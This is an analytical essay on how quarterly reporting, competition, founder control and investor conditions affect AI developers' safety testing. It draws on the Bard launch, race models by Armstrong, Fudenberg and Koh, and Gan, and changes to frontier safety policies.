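A hybrid reporter could end up worse off than under either alternative. It would keep the quarterly target, but investors would lose the auditor's review and the chief executive's certification that come with Form 10-Q. Managers would face the same pressure and have slightly more room to make results look better than they are.

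Refusing to give guidance looks more promising and needs no change in the law. Google refused to issue quarterly guidance when it went public in 2004. Analysts still made their own forecasts, but Google's managers had not publicly committed to a number. Refusing guidance removes only part of the pressure, and nobody has tested whether it improves safety.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies measures AI safety, and some apply poorly to AI developers. Kraft and colleagues found a decline in investment in plant and equipment, which AI developers are buying very rapidly. If quarterly pressure affects these companies, it is unlikely to make them underinvest in data centers.

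The injury study is a closer match for AI development. Like training and supervision at a factory, safety testing at an AI laboratory costs money now, and nobody notices when it works. The finding about output also applies, because a team hurrying to finish a model before the end of a quarter may skip checks even if its budget hasn't been cut. The effect was weaker where injuries cost employers more, which suggests it could be stronger at an AI developer, where the costs of a poorly tested model are harder to trace.

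There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect at AI developers. A factory manager who cuts training may save enough to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts instead of narrowly missing them, but most of an AI developer's spending goes on computing power, so cutting the safety team would hardly change its profit. AI developers have a stronger incentive to launch on time to bring in revenue, which Caskey and Ozel did not study. A serious accident could also damage an AI developer's reputation far more than an ordinary workplace injury damages a manufacturer's.

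No one can repeat the injury study on AI developers yet. Caskey and Ozel used 35,350 observations to find a difference of about 12%, and Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic together publish only 16 sets of results a year, which is too few. Researchers would also need a safety measure that companies have to record. US employers must record injuries, but no law requires AI developers to record how many weeks of testing their safety staff asked for before a launch and how many they got.

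## AI laboratories inside listed companies

Without a statistical study, the best evidence is what executives tell investors, what investors ask them, and what happened around particular launches. Google and Meta have built AI models while reporting quarterly for years. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has done so only since June.

### What investors ask about

On Alphabet's earnings call of 29 April 2026, executives answered about 16 questions from nine analysts. Eight were about computing power, chips and capital spending, six about search, shopping and advertising, and two about profit margins. Nobody asked how Google tests its models or what would make it withhold one from release, according to the transcript, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

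The executives hardly raised the subject either. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, listed "deep investment in our security layers to keep everything safe" among Google's advantages over other cloud providers, and described security software that Google sells. Pichai and the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, both spoke of acting responsibly, but they were talking about capital spending.

This was only one call, and the analysts' job is to forecast profits, so their silence doesn't show that investors would object to a delay. But a chief executive preparing for such a call must be ready to defend the capital budget, and can safely assume nobody will ask about a shortened test.

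One of Pichai's answers is evidence against the idea that quarterly pressure deprives research of resources. Asked how Alphabet divides its scarce computing power, he said that it starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train the most advanced models. He also said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Alphabet had been able to meet demand. Alphabet was therefore giving up some revenue that quarter for its laboratory. But the priority he described was building better models, and he didn't mention how much of the laboratory's computing power goes to safety research.

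Meta's investors have had similar concerns. On the October 2025 call, they asked about the return on capital spending, its effect on cash flow, and how people were using the Meta AI assistant, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary, *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Meta said on the call that more than a billion people used the assistant each month, and it linked rising use to better models, according to its own transcript (Meta, 2025). A year later, Pichai announced that the Gemini app had also reached a billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

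Executives present new models to investors as achievements. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called the launch of Gemini 3 "a major milestone". *Alphabet Pitches AI as Core Growth Engine in Post-Earnings Call*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Alphabet faced market pressure in early 2025 from investors who feared Google was losing ground in AI, and that its executives sounded far more assured once the model was out. If a laboratory holds back a finished model, its parent company has no comparable achievement to announce.

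### Safety as a legal cost

Listed companies do discuss safety with investors once a court or regulator makes it a financial liability. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) warned that trials over harm to young users "may ultimately result in a material loss". In August it settled with a group of state attorneys general and held a call with analysts solely about the settlement (*Update on Agreement with Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). The settlement cost Meta $10 billion in the third quarter. Without it, operating income would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

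As with workplace injuries, such costs give managers a reason to take care, but they can come very late. On the day Meta published those results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which had become public in 2018. Meta plans to appeal. A manager who weighed the risk before 2018 could have sold all their stock long before the penalty.

Investors were also quite forgiving. Meta's profit was almost 50% below their expectations, as The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported, yet its shares rose by as much as 7% after the results. Revenue had beaten the consensus forecast, and investors apparently treated the settlement as a one-off. They might treat the cost of extra safety tests the same way. A postponed launch is harder to excuse because it reduces revenue, which had reassured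 them about Meta.

### The launch of Bard

Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 is the best-known case of a listed company hurrying an AI product. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public as a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A month later, CNBC reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, had told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation.

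Less than two months later, on 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

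Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed, and had asked the company not to launch it. In March, members of a team that reviewed AI risks concluded that Bard was not ready, but their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

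This is good evidence that a large listed company will override its own reviewers when it fears falling behind, but poor evidence about the effects of quarterly reporting. Alphabet had published its quarterly results on 2 February, four days before it announced Bard, so it didn't rush the announcement to meet that deadline. Google had also reported quarterly throughout the period when it held LaMDA back, and the important change since then was a rival's launch of a popular chatbot.

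The fall in the share price is also ambiguous. Some investors may have sold because Google looked careless, and others because they thought Microsoft was winning. The first group would have wanted more testing and the second an earlier launch. The shares had recovered by May, so any lesson about carelessness was short-lived. The error was also a factual mistake about astronomy, which is very different from the dangerous capabilities that frontier safety frameworks cover.

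### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Founders of these companies can keep their jobs after a much worse quarter than an ordinary chief executive could. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, they can outvote all the other stockholders with just over one eleventh of the shares. Zuckerberg has had about 61% of Meta's votes in recent years with roughly 13% of its shares, so he can defeat a proposal even if every other stockholder supports it. Alphabet's founders have the same kind of control, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX.

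One advantage of founder control is that it lets a founder take losses for a distant goal. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2025, and stockholders could not stop the spending. A founder who wanted to hold back a dangerous model for six months could do so just as easily. Investors haven't necessarily suffered from founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the most promising companies can insist on such terms. Stock returns also leave out harm to anyone other than investors.

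But founders with this much control can also use it to go faster. In October 2025 Zuckerberg announced even higher spending on AI for 2026, and Meta's shares plunged. He told analysts that "we want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later, Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, about double the previous year's total. The stockholders wanted restraint for financial reasons, not for safety, and founder control made their objections easy to ignore.

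Google's founders have pushed for speed too. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Page and Brin had returned to help plan the company's response to ChatGPT. In February 2025 Brin urged Gemini staff to work about 60 hours a week and complained, according to The Verge, that Google kept building "nanny products" full of filters. Founder control weakens the pressure from other shareholders, but its effect on safety depends almost entirely on what one or two people want.

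Even founders can't completely ignore the share price. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, after it reported its results and spending plans, and within two weeks Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts. The cost of data centers has since made Meta and Alphabet more dependent on investors. Alphabet raised $49.6 billion from common and preferred stock, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold another $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes.

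In Stein's model, a company that has to issue stock cares more about its current share price. If Alphabet's shares fall by 10%, it has to sell 11% more of them to raise the same sum. *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026) reports that they fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading when the company published its third-quarter results, although revenue had in fact risen by 25%. In July the shares had dipped even though revenue beat the consensus forecast, which *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) attributes to heavy AI spending. Meta is planning a new class of non-voting stock, which would raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, but investors will still decide how much to pay for it.

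### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to put it partly beyond Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, with proposals including a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

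DeepMind was in a weak position because it depended on Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. But the loss was less than 2% of Alphabet's profit that year, so quarterly earnings can hardly have been the main reason for the refusal. A more likely reason is that Google didn't want to pay for technology it might later be unable to control. In April 2023, a month after opening Bard to the public, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and Pichai said the merger would speed up progress.

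Within the law, Google's own policies and managers now govern the laboratory's releases. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model approaches a dangerous capability level, internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council review the plan for handling the risk. This gives safety staff a formal way to object, but the framework gives none of these bodies the power to overrule Alphabet's chief executive. Google has also sometimes published safety documents for Gemini models late.

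### xAI's change of legal form

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly putting profit ahead of its founding mission.

Quarterly reporting cannot explain why xAI dropped its benefit status, because xAI was private and its future parent did not list until two years later. Later in the month of the change, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from private investors, but no public evidence shows that they asked for it to drop the status. The effect on safety is also uncertain, since benefit status mainly protects directors who want to be cautious. The episode does show that owners who choose a public-spirited legal form can drop it quietly if nobody outside the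 company has the power to object.

### Looking for the reporting cycle in launch dates

Meta released Muse Wonder about a week before publishing its results for the third quarter of 2026, which may make the release seem timed for the earnings report. The model added nothing to the reported revenue because the quarter had already ended, but Zuckerberg still named it among the quarter's "major milestones" (Meta, 2026).

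The timing could easily be a coincidence. A company reports four times a year, so a launch on a random day has about a 15% chance of falling in the two weeks before a report. A developer that releases several models a year will sometimes launch one in that window by chance. There is also no public evidence that Meta shortened its tests of Muse Wonder to release it before the report.

The reporting cycle's effect is easy to see in how listed companies present their models to investors, but not in how long they test those models. Google's behavior in 2022 and 2023 suggests that a rival's launch matters far more than the date of the next report. A better test would compare planned launch dates with actual ones. If quarterly pressure matters, companies are likely to be less willing to give safety staff an extra two weeks when the delay would push a launch into the next quarter. Alphabet, Meta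 and SpaceX could check this in their own records, but none has published the dates that outsiders would need.

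## How competition raises the price of caution

A delay costs more when a rival is about to launch. A company that postpones a model from November to January to run extra tests might lose $1 billion of revenue in one quarter, but most of its customers will still be there in January if no competitor has a better product. If a rival launches in December, some of those customers will sign with the rival and may not come back, so the company risks losing several years of revenue from them.

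### A two-company example

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, say $100 billion of future profit, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster is 5%. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time, and the chance of a disaster rises to 25%. If both are fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of a disaster is 40%. A disaster costs each company H, whoever caused it.

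A company's expected result is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of a disaster times H. With H = 100, the results for one company are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 45 | −15 |
| Company is fast | 65 | 10 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, hurrying yields 65 instead of 45, and if the rival hurries, it yields 10 instead of −15. Both companies therefore hurry and end up with 10 each, although they would have had 45 each if both had been careful. They take on extra risk without improving their chances of winning, which are the same in both cases.

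Caution can be the better choice when H is larger. Against a careful rival, haste adds 40 to a company's expected prize and 20% of H to its expected loss, so caution is better once H is above 200. Against a fast rival, haste adds the same 40 but only 15% of H to the expected loss, so caution isn't better until H is above about 267. Between 200 and 267, a company will be careful if it expects its rival to be careful and fast if it doesn't, so "both careful" and "both fast" are both stable. Above 267, caution is better whatever the rival does.

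Google's hurry to launch Bard after ChatGPT fits the middle range, because Google had held back its own chatbot while no other company had a popular one.

H includes only the harm to the company. If a disaster would also cause 1,000 in harm to everyone else, haste by both companies raises that expected harm from 50 to 400, but this gives neither company a reason to behave differently. Even a company's own losses restrain it only if its own haste makes a disaster more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the racers' calculations.

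Halving the prize to 50 has the same effect on the companies' choices as doubling the harm, H. This is partly why *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

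Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at

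s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and hostility falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same values, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or everyone's. In the second case, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but one that is only 0.2 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

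Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and they rarely win against many competitors.

The model has one race, one decision per team and one winner. In practice, AI developers release several systems a year, and several developers earn large revenues at once. A company that falls behind with one release can catch up with the next, and it can respond to what its rivals have just done.

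### What changes when companies can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety, meaning both technical research and society's preparedness, improves at a fixed rate slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company is level with safety or behind it. While it is ahead, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

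In the model, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both companies slow down, each gives up growth of only α − β, because the rival's progress would have taken back part of the gain. A company that slows down alone gives up the full α. The results therefore depend on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

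where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, the companies race. If it is above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is. Between the two, both outcomes are stable, as in the middle range of the two-company example. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a danger of 0.9, in which the leader would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down until its rival caught up and then racing. That small loss is still enough to make it race from the start, although both companies would be better off if both slowed down.

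Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of companies knowing each other's progress. If companies can hide their internal AI models until release, one can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the models stay hidden, the harder it is to sustain a joint slowdown, except when the danger is so great that companies would slow down anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team that knows its rival's position learns only whether it needs to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can also use that knowledge to respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion seems more relevant to AI developers, which compete repeatedly and can change their plans.

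In this model, patience also makes companies more likely to hold back if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. Quarterly pressure could weaken that restraint, since a chief executive who needs a high share price today has less reason to stick to a slowdown whose benefits are several years away. Fudenberg and Koh did not study share prices, so this is an inference from their result. They also assume that both companies know how dangerous racing is. In reality, a company that thinks the danger is small may race even when its rival would gladly slow down.

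Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to compare one company slowing down alone with all companies slowing down together. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies, each devoting half its computing power to making models more capable, get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one company followed that rule, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%.

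The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that competition is this strong in reality. Gan's companies also choose a speed once and keep to it, so unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't punish a rival for speeding up. This may make cooperation look harder than it is.

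Gan finds that if all three companies had to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because they would respond by racing faster. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, the same safety budget would reduce the risk to about 4%.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have written the same reasoning into their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

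Anthropic had reserved a similar right in October 2024. It reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, any extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

The size of the extra risk depends on the kind of danger. If one company already sells a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second model may add little risk, because anyone who wants the help can already get it. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each carelessly built model adds a separate risk. In the two-company example, the first company to hurry adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and the second adds another 15.

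A clause of this kind could in theory encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain a joint slowdown by threatening to race if anyone breaks it. But the threat works only if rivals know what would trigger it. OpenAI decides for itself which systems are high-risk and which safeguards are comparable, so rivals can't be sure which releases would trigger its clause. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could also give all of them grounds to lower their standards.

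Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It had made that commitment in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals, such as publishing regular risk reports, from what it thought the whole industry should do.

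Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping model training at Anthropic while its competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

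Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had abandoned the promise just as keeping it was becoming expensive. The organizers of a public statement against the company cited the decision again in November.

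The old promise required a company to stop at a threshold, which gave it a strong reason to conclude that its model was just below that level. Removing the threshold removes this incentive, but also the clearest test of whether the company has kept its promise.

According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant. These conditions leave a lot to judgment. In September the media scholar Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but a month later Mowshowitz said its models had recently struggled against OpenAI's.

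This is the clearest known case of competition weakening a written safety commitment, because Anthropic named its rivals as a reason. Quarterly reporting can't have been the direct cause, since the company was still private. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic was motivated by fear of reckless rivals and how much by a wish to protect its sales, because both motives lead to the same decision.

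### Whether caution loses customers

Amodei has long argued that safety and commercial success can go together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This could work if customers prefer careful products or rivals copy careful practices.

Customers do have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that leaks its data or ignores its instructions, and a hospital doesn't want one that invents facts. In the two-company example, suppose customers' distrust could cut a fast company's chance of beating a careful one from 90% to 60%, with H still at 100. Against a careful rival, a company would then get 35 by hurrying and 45 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would get 10 by hurrying and 15 by being careful. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and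 this holds as long as a fast company's chance of beating a careful one is below 65%.

Gan's model gives a similar result. Arriving first is worth less if customers can easily switch to a better model later. When the outcome of the contest depends half as much on arrival dates, the modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

The evidence from real customers is less encouraging. Anthropic has become one of the world's most valuable companies with a reputation for caution, so caution is compatible with success. But this doesn't show that customers paid for the caution, since they may have just liked its models. Mowshowitz likewise blamed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on the quality of its models.

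Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A company that buys a coding assistant gains little from tests showing that the underlying model won't help a stranger make a weapon. A developer can therefore expect the market to reward reliability and data security much more than protection for people who are not its customers.

Companies do copy some of one another's safety practices. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so imitation explains only part of this. Imitation is clearer in a more recent case. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Amodei promised to let independent evaluators into Anthropic, Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

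Letting evaluators in does little to slow a company down, which may be why a rival was willing to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish who can stop a release and how long its checks take, because it can do so without revealing anything about its models' capabilities or agreeing to slow down.

### Slowing down together

Other leaders welcomed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement on pacing development.

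Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, is more guarded. Anthropic makes every step except the evaluators depend on what rivals do, and warns investors that the business will lose to those rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI). Investors could therefore see a slowdown by Anthropic alone as a threat to the whole business.

Conditional support of this kind fits the middle range of the two-company example, where each company would slow down if it could rely on the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could reveal progress on unreleased models, so a company could not speed up unnoticed. Anthropic's one unilateral step could therefore make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, if the evaluators can tell rivals what they see.

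Karpf doubts that monitoring would be enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them up. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. That is a fair point about incentives, but delaying the IPO would not have slowed Anthropic's competitors.

The companies' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not cover the speed of development. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains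 no penalties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". Gan argues that the accord could lower the risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up.

A joint promise to slow down could also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. An agreement between two companies not to release a model before June would come close to that, even if their motive was safety. US courts have been unsympathetic to this defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

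There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow down. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt. Companies that can agree to slow down for safety could also agree to delay work on safety, or use an agreement to keep out newcomers. Smaller AI laboratories were already unhappy in August, when Washington withheld the details of a voluntary framework it had discussed with the major companies (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

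Some forms of cooperation are legally safer than others. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Shared methods for testing models should therefore be easier to defend than shared release dates. But companies that share tests can still race each other, so the agreements that would slow development most are also the hardest to defend.

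Legislation could remove much of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and a law would also bind developers that refused to sign an agreement. Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A US law would still leave foreign developers free to race, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei expects the perceived need to stay ahead of China to limit how far democracies slow down.

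## Investor conditions, computing bills and the choice to stay private

A private developer publishes no quarterly accounts, but the people who fund it can still set deadlines. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Outside investors have to cover most of a gap like that.

### Money with a deadline

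In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and a cap limited what investors could earn. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business, or the investment would turn into debt.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline in March 2025. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. It said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at stake was about one and a half times OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, and SoftBank finished paying in December.

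The deadline didn't settle the terms of the restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank did not withdraw. Neither investment is known to have depended on launching a model. The investments are good evidence that investors can hurry a decision about who controls a developer, but not that investors have shortened any tests.

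Amazon's investment in OpenAI came closer to rewarding technical progress. In February 2026 Amazon promised $15 billion at once and $35 billion later. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that it must pay the second part if OpenAI goes public or reaches a secret milestone, but that this obligation lapses at the end of 2028. During the negotiations, The Information reported that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks), according to The Standard. When $35 billion depends on such a milestone, a developer has a strong reason to reach it quickly and interpret it loosely.

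But Amazon had paid the whole sum by August, although neither event had happened. Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft, according to *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张's Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report. A developer that investors are eager to back can therefore be under less pressure than the written conditions suggest.

Anthropic has a financing agreement that depends on its sales. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google promised Anthropic in March 2026 up to $20 billion in further financing until December 2030, subject to targets for revenue over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the money tied to that target. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past.

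After a delay of a few weeks, a 12-month target is much easier to meet than a quarterly forecast, because the delay costs a much smaller share of a year's revenue than of a quarter's. The delay would matter only if Anthropic was already close to missing the target.

### Bills that fall due anyway

Developers reserve computing power years before they know how much they will sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus put its commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total is larger than the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimated in October.

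Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. An earlier version of the total, $895.4 billion, included $213.8 billion subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But by Sean's calculation in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end those three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

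Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on computing, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay its bills.

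Fixed computing bills make a delay more expensive, but by less than the full bill. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion this quarter and use $300 million of computing power. A developer that pays only for what it uses would save the $300 million by waiting, so the delay would cost it $700 million. A developer that has already committed to the capacity would lose the full $1 billion, unless it could use the idle computers for something else. It usually could, by serving more customers with older models, training new ones or running the extra safety tests. The rest of the bill is the same no matter when the model goes on sale, so it is a reason to launch early only if the company might run short of cash.

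Anthropic has enough money to pay its computing bills, and postponing one model by six weeks would hardly change that. The bills due in the year from October average about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. But the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), in addition to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reported before the listing.

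A slowdown lasting several years would be much harder to afford, because the bills rise to an average of nearly $120 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Computing costs were already 58% of revenue in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That leaves some room for weak sales or a deliberate slowdown, but both at once could use it up.

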